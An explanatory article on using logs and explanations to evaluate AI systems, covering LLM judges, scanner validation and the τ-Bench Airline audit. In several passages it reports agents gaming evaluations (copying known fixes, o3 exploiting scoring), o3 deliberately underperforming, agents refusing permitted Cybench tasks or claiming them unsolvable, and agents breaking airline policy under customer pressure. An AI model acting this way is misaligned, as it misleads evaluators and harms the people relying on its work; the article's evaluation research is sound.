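# Using Explanations in the Evaluation of AI Systems

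## What a score leaves out and what an explanation can add

An evaluation of an AI system gives it a series of tasks, grades its outputs and reports a score, usually the share of tasks it passed. Developers and buyers rely on scores when deciding whether to release or use a system. A score shows how often the system succeeded, while an explanation is a claim about why it gave a certain output, or why it passes some tasks and fails others.

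Suppose that two coding systems each fix 80% of the bugs in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The first works out what is wrong in the code and writes a repair. The second searches the project's version history, finds the repair that the human developers made later, and copies it. The first system may still be able to fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet, but the second would have nothing to copy. Copying the repair is a shortcut, a way of getting the right answer without using the ability under test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists real cases of agents (models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter) that looked up a project's future state in its version history.

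A shortcut can also be enough to solve a whole benchmark. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely reach F1 scores above 0.98. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. Verma built a classifier that saw only each article's subject label. It scored 1.000 because the real and fake articles have no labels in common. Classifiers that read the text scored about 0.99, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't show whether a classifier used the text or only the labels.

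The text classifiers probably succeeded mostly by recognizing house style, since all the real articles came from one newswire. Verma trained three classifiers on this collection and tested them on LIAR, a separate set of fact-checked claims, where none did better than always guessing the more common label. Part of the drop may come from the change of format, since LIAR contains short claims rather than articles. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that is still larger than the simple classifier, scored higher on the original collection (0.9993) but lost 12.9 points of average precision when the topics changed, compared with 5.2 for the simple classifier.

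### Performance, competence and validity

Performance is the observed result on a test, and competence is the general ability the tester wants to measure. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied it to machines. Two systems can perform alike for different reasons, as the two coding systems do. They can also have the same competence but perform differently, because something unrelated to the ability interferes.

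Firestone's example of the latter is infants, who drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but perhaps only because they have poor motor control. Psychologists therefore switched to a task that does not require motor control, a puppet show in which some objects float without support, and infants stared longer at the floating ones. Removing an obstacle does not always reveal an ability, though. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one among humans and taught him sign language. He still failed to learn its grammar, which made a missing ability the better explanation.

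A low score therefore needs explaining as much as a high one. Kirgis and colleagues mention that a scoring bug in HCAST, a suite of tasks for agents, led to a 16% underestimate for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A score has internal validity if it reflects the ability that the test claims to measure, and external validity if that ability carries over to real use. The fake-news benchmark lacks internal validity. As an example of weak external validity, Kirgis and colleagues point to SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Project maintainers would decline to merge about half of the solutions that pass its tests.

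Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on what the evaluator claims. For example, an agent might run out of its allotted text budget halfway through a simulated cyberattack. If the evaluator claims to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the budget damages internal validity. If the claim covers only this model with this budget, the score is sound, but its external validity is in doubt. A pass-or-fail score also treats all failures as equal, so a coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes an entire branch of the project.

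### What one checked answer is worth

Informativeness is how much an evaluation's result narrows the possible accounts of what a system can do and why. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

An evaluator has two hypotheses about a coding system and gives each a probability of 50%. Under the competence hypothesis the system mostly works its repairs out. Under the shortcut hypothesis it mostly copies them. The score comes in at 80%, and both hypotheses made that score equally likely, say 10% each. Bayes' rule then gives the shortcut hypothesis a probability of

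(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.5

which is where it started. The evaluator now knows how often the system passes and has learned nothing about which hypothesis is true.

Next the evaluator picks one correct answer and finds out how the system got it. The evidence might come from the log (the full record of the run), or from the rule that the system gives for its answer, as in the ConceptARC study of visual puzzles. Even a competent system may take a shortcut now and then, so let 5% of its correct answers rest on one. Under the shortcut hypothesis the figure is 60%. If the answer does turn out to rest on a shortcut, the probability of the shortcut hypothesis becomes

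(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.300 / 0.325 ≈ 0.923

or about 92%. If the answer is clean, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.200 / 0.675 ≈ 0.296

or about 30%. The two outcomes are lopsided. One copied repair nearly settles the matter, whereas it takes three clean answers in a row to push the shortcut hypothesis below 10%, and that assumes each answer is independent evidence.

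The evaluator does not know in advance which outcome will turn up, so the value of checking is an average over both. Uncertainty about a two-way question is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), in bits, where p is the probability of one side. At 50% it is 1 bit, and at certainty it is 0. After a shortcut the remaining uncertainty is H(0.923) = 0.391, and after a clean answer it is H(0.296) = 0.877. The first outcome has a probability of 0.325 and the second 0.675, so on average

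0.325 × 0.391 + 0.675 × 0.877 ≈ 0.72 bits

remain, and checking one answer yields 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The score yielded zero.

This assumes that the evaluator never misreads an answer. If the check instead gives the wrong verdict one time in five, in both directions, the verdict "shortcut" appears 56% of the time under the shortcut hypothesis (0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2) and 23% of the time under the competence hypothesis (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). One such verdict raises the probability of the shortcut hypothesis only to 71%, and the average yield drops to 0.08 bits, less than a third of what an error-free check would yield.

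How useful 0.28 bits are depends on what the evaluator will do with them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it can be expected to improve a specified decision. Suppose an evaluator rejects any system with more than a 20% chance of relying on the shortcut. A single perfect check has no value here, because it moves the chance from 50% to either 30% or 92%, and the evaluator would reject the system in every case. Two checks can be useful, because two clean answers lower the chance to 15%.

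### The arguments of 2023

The complaint that scores explain too little became a specific proposal in April 2023, when Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues called for task-by-task results in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Its error rate was 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would have produced a much higher accuracy. Another example is a breast-cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found.

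Outsiders could rarely make such breakdowns themselves. Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They recommended that researchers report performance by task features, design benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publish every system's result on every task, along with the tasks' labels and annotations. They also warned that anyone who slices results finely enough will find a slice that looks bad by chance, so researchers should choose the features beforehand where they can and correct for the number of comparisons.

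A breakdown shows where a system fails, which is only part of an explanation. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) looked for the rest in psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, which explains results on many tests by a few underlying abilities called constructs. They argued that benchmarks lack explanatory power because nobody designs them around constructs, so a failure on one task does little to predict failure on others. As evidence that constructs could work for AI, they cited an analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for much of the difference between models.

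That evidence is suggestive, but 29 models is a small sample, and such factors describe how models differ from one another, not what happens inside any one of them. Wang and colleagues also expected that an evaluator could confidently predict how well a system would do as a medical assistant from its levels of communication and clinical reasoning, without testing it on specific medical tasks. Their evidence for this kind of prediction came mostly from studies of people. They were more careful about using human tests on AI systems, because reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire hardly affects a person's answers but can substantially change a language model's. Later researchers took up the constructive part of the proposal in ability profiles, which record a system's level on each of several abilities.

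Three years later, the data Burnell and colleagues asked for are still scarce. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes how evaluators routinely discard individual results after computing the average. To address this, it presents OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. The obstacle to releasing such data is therefore apparently not technical.

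Scores are still misleading for comparing models that are nearly level, which is where people use them most. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put each question to the models in several wordings and measured how reliably each model answered across them. Among 164 pairs of models within 3 points of each other in accuracy, 143 (87%) differed more in reliability than in accuracy. A buyer who needs the right answer every time could easily pick the less reliable model by looking only at accuracy.

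### Evaluating with explanations and evaluating explanations

An evaluator, in the sense used here, uses explanations to reach a verdict on an AI system. Much of the literature on explanation and evaluation has a different aim. Research on explainable AI usually evaluates the explanation method itself, for example by testing whether a heatmap over an image marks the regions that drove the classification. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 362 publications on that problem and sorts their measures into 41 groups.

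In *Explanation as Evaluation* (2026), Groth, Cochez and colleagues make the same distinction, then go further by proposing to treat the quality of a system's explanations as a measure of its performance. Most uses of explanations in evaluation are more modest. In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), for example, a program generates explanations of how question-answering systems did on a benchmark. To test the explanations, the researchers asked 41 people to use them to predict a system's behaviour. The majority predicted correctly in 80% of cases.

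The two activities cannot be fully separated, because a bad explanation can mislead an evaluator about the system. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that labels a picture "bird" and a heatmap that highlights an odd region. The classifier may be relying on the wrong part of the picture, or it may be using the bird while the heatmap is wrong. A sensible-looking heatmap can also mislead, because an unfaithful explanation, one that poorly reflects what actually produced the output, can make a flawed model look sound. The evaluator is again relying on an unreliable check, but in practice doesn't know its error rate. The quality of an explanation method therefore matters to an evaluator to the extent that the verdict on the system depends on it.

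### Matching the explanation to the question

Which explanation to look for depends on the question and on how much of the system the evaluator can see. Evaluators can learn a lot from logs without seeing the model's internals. In *From Features to Actions* (2026), a language model graded agents' behaviour from reconstructed logs alone. But the log has to contain the information needed to answer the question. The agent's actions may be enough to recognise capable behaviour, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the evaluator also needs the full instructions to decide whether the agent cheated, since these determine what counted as cheating.

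For a system that gives one answer to one input, feature attribution can serve a similar purpose by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. It suits cases like one that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, where a classifier of skin-cancer photographs used the presence of a ruler as an important cue. Sometimes an evaluator can check what a model relies on without an attribution method, by withholding the input that is supposed to matter. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports a model whose score on VSI-Bench, a test of visual understanding, rose after further training by 20.4 points with visual input and by 18.8 points without it.

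Questions about mechanism are the most demanding to answer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while one computes the answer soundly and the other relies on a brittle rule of thumb. If no available test distinguishes the two, the evaluator has to examine the models' internals, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires, and Lee and colleagues concede that many current claims about mechanisms are too unstable to rely on.

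| The evaluator's question | Type of explanation | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Was the score earned? | An account of how the system reached individual correct answers, from logs, stated reasons or feature attribution | Answers and logs, with full instructions and grading; for feature attribution, the means to rerun the system on altered inputs, and for some methods its internals |
| Where did the run fail? | Failure attribution: the step, component or agent that caused the failure | The complete log, with tool results and error messages; to confirm a cause, the means to rerun from the suspect step |
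| What kinds of task fail? | A pattern across tasks: a breakdown by task features, or an ability profile set against the tasks' demands | Results for every task, and labels for what each task requires; no view of the internals |
| What mechanism is at work? | A claim about the computation inside the model, from probes or from interventions on its activations | The model's weights and internal activations |

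## Reading the logs of a run step by step

An agent's log has three parts. The inputs are what the agent had before it acted: the task instructions, the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the task) and the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent). In the execution loop, the model writes some reasoning, usually calls a tool and receives the result, then repeats the process until it submits an answer or hits a limit. A run can take anywhere from a few of these steps to thousands. The outputs are the final submission and its grading. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also logging the grader's input, instructions and decision, because a rigid matching rule or an outdated answer key can cause a correct submission to be graded as a failure.

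To look for missing tools, an evaluator only has to search the tool results in the log for errors such as "command not found". Detecting cheating requires reading the full instructions, and deciding whether the benchmark graded a run fairly requires the answer key as well. To test whether a behaviour makes success less likely, the evaluator needs the outcome of every run, including those where the behaviour didn't occur.

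Parts of a log that look like clutter can matter. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested.

The main practical difficulty is the volume of text. According to Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for this work, one transcript can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, for a single case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, concluded that it could not review every transcript by hand. Evaluators therefore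 read a sample themselves and leave the rest to an LLM judge, a language model that applies a rubric (a written decision procedure) in place of a human rater.

### From a general question to a tested scanner

Dubois and colleagues work at UK AISI, its US counterpart and several other organisations, and their seven steps summarise what evaluators there already do. Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles that overlap with much of this, which is unsurprising because four people worked on both papers.

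Step 1 is to decide what the analysis is for. Kirgis and colleagues' first principle is a stricter version of this, which is to choose between checking internal validity, checking external validity and looking for dangerous actions that scores would not reveal. Dubois and colleagues use one example for all the steps. They ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text, and the scores were lower than they expected. They wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the evaluation, so they were checking internal validity.

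In step 2 the evaluator puts the logs into a database that can sort them by model, task and result. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models. An evaluator who wants to know why runs crash would need to keep such runs.

This is also the time to apply the second principle and confirm that the logs cover what the question needs. That material also has to reach the judge, and it can be left out without anyone noticing. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* documentation, the standard LLM judge in the log-analysis tool Inspect Scout does not receive system messages unless the evaluator changes a setting. Customer-service benchmarks often put the company's policy in the system message, so with the default setting the judge would look for policy violations without seeing the policy.

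Step 3 is to read some logs, which Dubois and colleagues warn that people tend to rush or skip. Logs can be sampled at random, but they also suggest going straight to the runs most likely to be odd: successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that stopped near a limit, and cases where a model solved the hard tasks but failed the easy ones. In the Cybench logs, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A simple search for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed clear refusals that were worded differently.

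In step 4, the evaluator replaces the general question with one they can answer from a log. "Did the evaluation work?" became "Are failures due to refusals?", and the signals were explicit phrases such as "I'm not able to" and, less obviously, drifting into unrelated activity. Kirgis and colleagues describe the same process as a funnel, in which the evaluator starts with a broad question, reads transcripts to find out what could be confused with the target behaviour, and narrows the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

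Step 5 is to build the scanner, Dubois and colleagues' term for any automated method of finding a pattern in logs. They used an LLM judge with four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. It had to read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. They tried it on 10 transcripts, then 20, and saw that the judge sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they made the prompt more explicit. They also advise having the judge write an explanation before it gives a label and cite the lines it relied on, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the log.

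In step 6, the evaluator compares the scanner's labels with human labels. The comparison should include logs that the scanner did not flag, so that the evaluator can find cases it missed. Ideally, the human raters should not know what the scanner decided. On 400 samples, the refusal judge reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal occurred, and it chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time.

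That is about as good as such results get, but the conditions were favourable because refusals are fairly easy to recognise and a single researcher supplied the labels. The comparison also led the team to widen the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, and they tested the new version on the same validation set. The third principle of Kirgis and colleagues is stricter. It calls for human validation wherever possible on held-out logs, which were not used to refine the rubric, because a rubric can fit the examples used to refine it and do worse on new ones.

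Step 7 is to use the results. Some results can be used without statistics. For example, if the scanner finds a missing tool, the evaluator can install it and run the task again. Other results support general claims, and the accuracy of those claims depends on how often the scanner is wrong and whether it tends to overcount or undercount.

### Two kinds of error

Precision is the share of flagged logs that show the behaviour. Recall is the share of logs with the behaviour that the scanner flags. A false positive lowers precision and a false negative lowers recall. Tightening a rubric usually raises precision but lowers recall.

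For rare and serious incidents, recall matters more than precision. Suppose a coding agent deleted a database in 5 of 1,000 runs. One scanner flags 50 runs, including all 5. Its precision is only 10%, but a person can read the 50 logs and discard the 45 false alarms. Another scanner has 100% precision but flags only 3 runs, so it misses two deletions that nobody will then look for. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to minimise false negatives in such cases.

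False positives matter more when the evaluator wants to know how common a behaviour is or how it relates to success. Nobody will check every flag by hand, so the false ones stay in the data and distort the estimate, as misses do. The evaluator therefore needs to know both the false positive rate and the miss rate.

### Relating labels to outcomes

The fourth principle is to measure how the labels relate to the outcomes, starting with how often the behaviour occurs in passed runs and in failed ones. If agents try to cheat mostly in runs that they fail anyway, cheating can't have inflated the score by much. The same count can be used to check the rubric, because a rubric for a failure mode that flags more successes than failures is probably measuring something else, although the benchmark may also be at fault.

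The next figure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of success with the behaviour divided by the probability without it. Take 400 runs, of which 100 contain a refusal. If 10 of those 100 pass, and 120 of the other 300 do, then

risk ratio = (10/100) / (120/300) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

and a run with a refusal is a quarter as likely to pass. It doesn't follow that refusals caused the failures. Agents may refuse more often on the hardest challenges, which they would have failed in any case. With enough data, a regression that accounts for task and model can remove some of this distortion, but Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

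One experiment is to rerun the tasks where the agent refused, with a change that stops the refusals. Some failed runs would pass on a second attempt anyway, so the evaluator should also rerun a comparison group of failures that contained no refusal.

### The τ-Bench Airline case

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to τ-Bench Airline, the company Sierra's benchmark of 50 customer-service tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The agent must follow the airline's written policy as it talks to this simulated customer and looks up and changes database records. The grader then checks the result against an answer key.

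Because a customer-service agent has to be dependable, evaluators usually report pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. The estimate is

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

where T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of runs on task i, cᵢ is the number of those runs that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs, for example, the task contributes C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56/252 ≈ 0.22 to pass^5, although the agent succeeded 80% of the time. With exactly five runs, a task counts only if all five succeed. In early results from Sierra, agents built on models such as GPT-4 solved fewer than half the tasks, and only about 25% when they had to repeat the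 same task eight times.

The data came from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of runs succeeded, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these tasks to write a rubric for deciding whether a run failed because of the agent or because of the benchmark. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric using the policy, the log and the answer key. A judge could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had complied with the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer, and a specific fault in the task best explained the failure. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

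They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, such as one that required a cancellation the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions, such as one in which the customer doesn't want a certificate to be "wasted", a term the task doesn't define. The other eight had database or grading errors, including an upgrade tool that changed only the price of a booking. Without these tasks, average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

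The claim that the benchmark hid real ability rests on the manual check, because the average would have risen just as much if the 25 excluded tasks had been sound but very hard. The two averages imply that those tasks had an average pass^5 of about 1.6%, since (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8. The search had started from tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing half of a benchmark roughly doubles the average whenever the removed half scores close to zero.

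Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, had already audited the same tasks manually at Amazon. Kirgis and colleagues learned of that audit only after finishing their own. The table below compares the Amazon audit and the two LLM judges with the manual check by Kirgis and colleagues, treating their check as correct.

| Who checked the 50 tasks | Tasks flagged | Of these, flagged by the manual check | Precision | Recall |
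|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, by hand | 25 | 25 | – | – |
| Cuadron and colleagues, by hand | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The two human audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, whereas two audits that flagged this many tasks at random would agree on about 25. So the faults are mostly real, though the audits disagreed about almost a fifth of the tasks. The judges alone would not have been good enough, because GPT-5 caught nearly every faulty task but also flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. The third principle recommends testing on held-out logs, but these figures include the tasks that shaped the rubric.

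Cuadron and colleagues also provide better evidence of hidden ability, because they repaired the tasks and ran the models again instead of leaving tasks out. One of the original answer keys required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task. After the repairs, GPT-5's score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, and that of Qwen3, an open-weight model, from 49.3% to 58.5%.

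This comparison still counts all the tasks, so a rise was not guaranteed. Some of the rise may have come from easier tasks, because the team also added detail to customer instructions after judging 31 of the 50 under-specified. The repairs also moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first, which fits the pattern that Kirgis and colleagues used as a warning sign, where stronger agents do worse on a broken task.

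Agents could pass some of the faulty tasks. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists 24 faulty tasks instead of 25 and publishes results with and without them, in *τ-bench (airline, original)* and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Accuracy averages about 44% over 13 agents on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 that remain without the faulty ones. If both pages use the same runs, the agents passed the faulty tasks about a quarter of the time, though hardly ever five times in a row. An ambiguous instruction could easily produce this result, because an agent would sometimes happen to choose the interpretation that matches the answer key.

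The procedure could only find scores that were too low, because the rubric's first step discards every run that the benchmark marked as a success. Correcting passes that agents didn't earn takes a separate search. It is also unclear whether the judges had access to each run's result. Kirgis and colleagues write that they withheld it, but the rubric's first step requires the judge to check it. A judge given a failed result may be more likely to report a fault in the benchmark, which might explain some of the false positives.

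### Persuasion resistance

The second part of the case study concerns external validity. Real customers will press an agent for refunds and exceptions, but only some τ-Bench tasks include this. Kirgis and colleagues took the 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids, and used an LLM judge to look for runs in which the agent gave in. Under the rubric, a run counts only if a clear rule applied, the customer pressed the agent, and the agent then broke the rule to give the customer what they wanted. Accidental errors, such as cancelling the wrong booking, do not count.

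Persuasion resistance is 1 minus the rate of such violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline that compared only their pass^5 scores would not see that GPT-4 Turbo would be far more likely to hand out refunds.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some models would "likely degrade catastrophically" with adversarial customers. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from 13 tasks with a simulated customer, especially since the precision and recall in the table are for a different rubric. Still, the difference between the two models is large enough to justify a proper test before deployment.

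### How reliable are LLM judges on long logs?

An LLM judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has to look for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three LLM judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had tampered with its environment or used excessive resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking all the actions in a long log and working out their combined effect.

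A judge can also have high recall without detecting any faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a single fault into each, so that he knew which runs were bad. A mid-sized model judged them from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, its recall was between 34% and 76%. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was identical to that for the clean run, so its recall measured only how often it flagged runs, whether or not they were faulty.

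To correct for this, Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. On these faults the difference is zero, as it should be. When the judge received every step but only had to assess the reply, the difference rose to 0.69. When it was also told to check each step, the difference reached 1.00, the maximum. Logs from a scripted support desk are much tidier than real ones, so the perfect result may not carry over. But the comparison with clean runs is easy to copy, and it would expose a judge that merely flags a lot.

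*BabelJudge* (2026) uses a similar method, deliberately damaging a good log, and names errors a judge may make when comparing two runs. The judge may prefer the longer run even if the extra steps achieve nothing, or miss a call to a tool that doesn't exist or a call with the wrong values. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests judges against human labels for each step, in desktop computer runs of up to hundreds of steps. The judge has to identify which subgoal a step serves and whether the step made any progress towards it.

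Labelled logs for such tests are still scarce. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, was already using LLM monitors to check its own evaluations when it realised that it had no verified examples to test the monitors on. It then built *MALT* (2025), a set of manually reviewed transcripts in which agents exploit the scoring or deliberately underperform, along with harmless runs for comparison. Dubois and colleagues still list as open questions how fast reliability falls as transcripts get longer and how many logs a validation set needs.

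### Tools

The studies above mainly use two tools. One is Inspect Scout, an open-source program that UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. Evaluators can write their own scanners or use ready-made ones. UK AISI's overview, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, describes scanners for refusals, signs of evaluation awareness, and calls to unavailable tools. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documentation adds that the program accepts logs from several other systems, splits logs that are too long for the judge, and compares scanner results with human labels.

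Kirgis and colleagues used Docent, a tool from Transluce. Docent used to centre on refining a rubric, but Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way of working. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes the replacement, in which a coding agent writes a script that alternates between queries and reading steps. A query selects logs, for example all the runs on tasks where a new model did worse than the old one. A reading step then sends each selected log to a language model with a question, and later steps can count or group the answers. The evaluator can inspect each step, and rerunning the script repeats only the steps that changed.

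Transluce's advice on how to word questions is useful with any tool. A model asked to compare two logs will probably report a difference even if there isn't one. If an evaluator suspects that one agent explores fewer files than another, it is safer to have the model measure exploration in each log separately and then compare the numbers than to ask whether the suspicion is right. Asking about something the logs don't show is also risky, because the model may make up an answer.

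### Cost and the problem of judging the judge

One practical objection is that reading million-token logs several times with an expensive model costs money that could pay for more runs or tasks. Another is that if evaluators distrust a benchmark's automatic grading, it seems odd to check it using a language model with a complicated rubric, since someone then has to check the model's judgments too.

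Kirgis and colleagues reply to the first objection that a judge reads a log only a few times, whereas the agent had to process its growing history at every step. Rough arithmetic supports this. If a log grows evenly to 200,000 tokens over 100 steps, the agent processes an average of 100,000 tokens per step, or about 10 million in total. A judge that reads the finished log five times processes 1 million. The difference in cost is smaller, because providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, and human checking adds to the cost of reading logs. More runs would also have been a poor use of the budget in the airline case, because 25 tasks were broken and more runs would only have measured their scores more precisely.

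They answer the second objection by arguing that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a competent judge. The evidence on narrow checks supports this. The argument is less convincing for questions about a whole run, where the judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* had trouble and the airline judges needed human correction on about a third of the tasks they flagged.

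How much human work remains depends on whether the fault lies in the task or in the agent's behaviour. A broken answer key affects every run of its task, so fifty human decisions were enough to correct the whole airline set, even though the 13 models produced at least 3,250 runs (Pass^5 requires at least five per task). Such corrections can carry over to later versions of the benchmark. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, one such version, includes fixes to the airline tasks that came largely from outside audits, especially Amazon's. But an agent gives in to persuasion in individual runs, and the evaluator has to trust the judge for most of those.

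People have to make the final check, and they can disagree, as the two airline audits did on nine tasks. Both teams published their findings and reasons for each task, so a reader who doubts a verdict can check that task. A more cautious evaluator could exclude only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged.

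## Correcting a score after learning how it was earned

When an evaluator learns from the logs that an agent didn't earn a pass, or wasn't to blame for a failure, they have to replace the original grade. If only the grading was wrong, they can regrade the saved output. If the agent looked up the answer, or failed because it lacked a tool, regrading won't help, because nobody knows how the agent would have done otherwise. The evaluator then has to fix the problem and run the task again, or choose a rule for scoring the run as it stands.

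### Scores that are too high

The most direct way for an agent to inflate its score is to look up the answer. Many coding benchmarks consist of bugs that public projects have already fixed, so the fixes are online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The audit covered 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks from real projects, where solutions are graded with tests that the agent can't see. An LLM judge read each log without knowing whether the run had passed. According to the judge, the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project's version history.

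An agent can also take a shortcut that the designers left open by accident. In each of the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, the agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in 20 of the tasks, such as a file that already contained the result. Earlier agents rarely got far enough into the tasks for anyone to notice the shortcuts.

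Some agents interfere with the grading. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring or the task setup in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that agents could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench.

### Scores that are too low

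Missing software is one of the easiest causes of a low score to fix. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers at Transluce raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. They also cite CORE-Bench, whose original answer check accepted too narrow a range of numbers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

Besides the HCAST scoring bug, a clear example of faulty grading comes from SWE-Bench Pro, which *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired. The original grader could not install its tests if the agent had edited one of the same files, even when a correct solution required that edit. This caused 44 failed runs across two models. After the repair, no run failed for this reason.

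Refusals, such as those in the Cybench logs, also count as failures. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, caught o3 deliberately giving wrong answers to science questions after reasoning that a good result would count against it. In both cases, the evaluator can't tell from the log what the model would have scored if it had tried.

The scaffold can matter more than any of these. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with one scaffold and 94.9% with another. The lower score is accurate for that combination of model and scaffold, but it would seriously underestimate the model's ability.

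The τ-Bench Airline correction covered only failures, but Nadgir and colleagues also checked passes. They looked for failed runs in which the agent had in fact solved the task, and for passed runs in which it had skipped the reproduction or done the wrong calculation. An LLM judge read the runs first, and people then inspected every failed task and everything the judge had flagged.

### Failure, discard or success

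Suppose that an agent completes n runs, of which h are honest passes and c are passes that it got by cheating. The evaluator can count the cheating runs as failures, discard them or count them as successes, which gives

failure: h/n  discard: h/(n − c)  success: (h + c)/n

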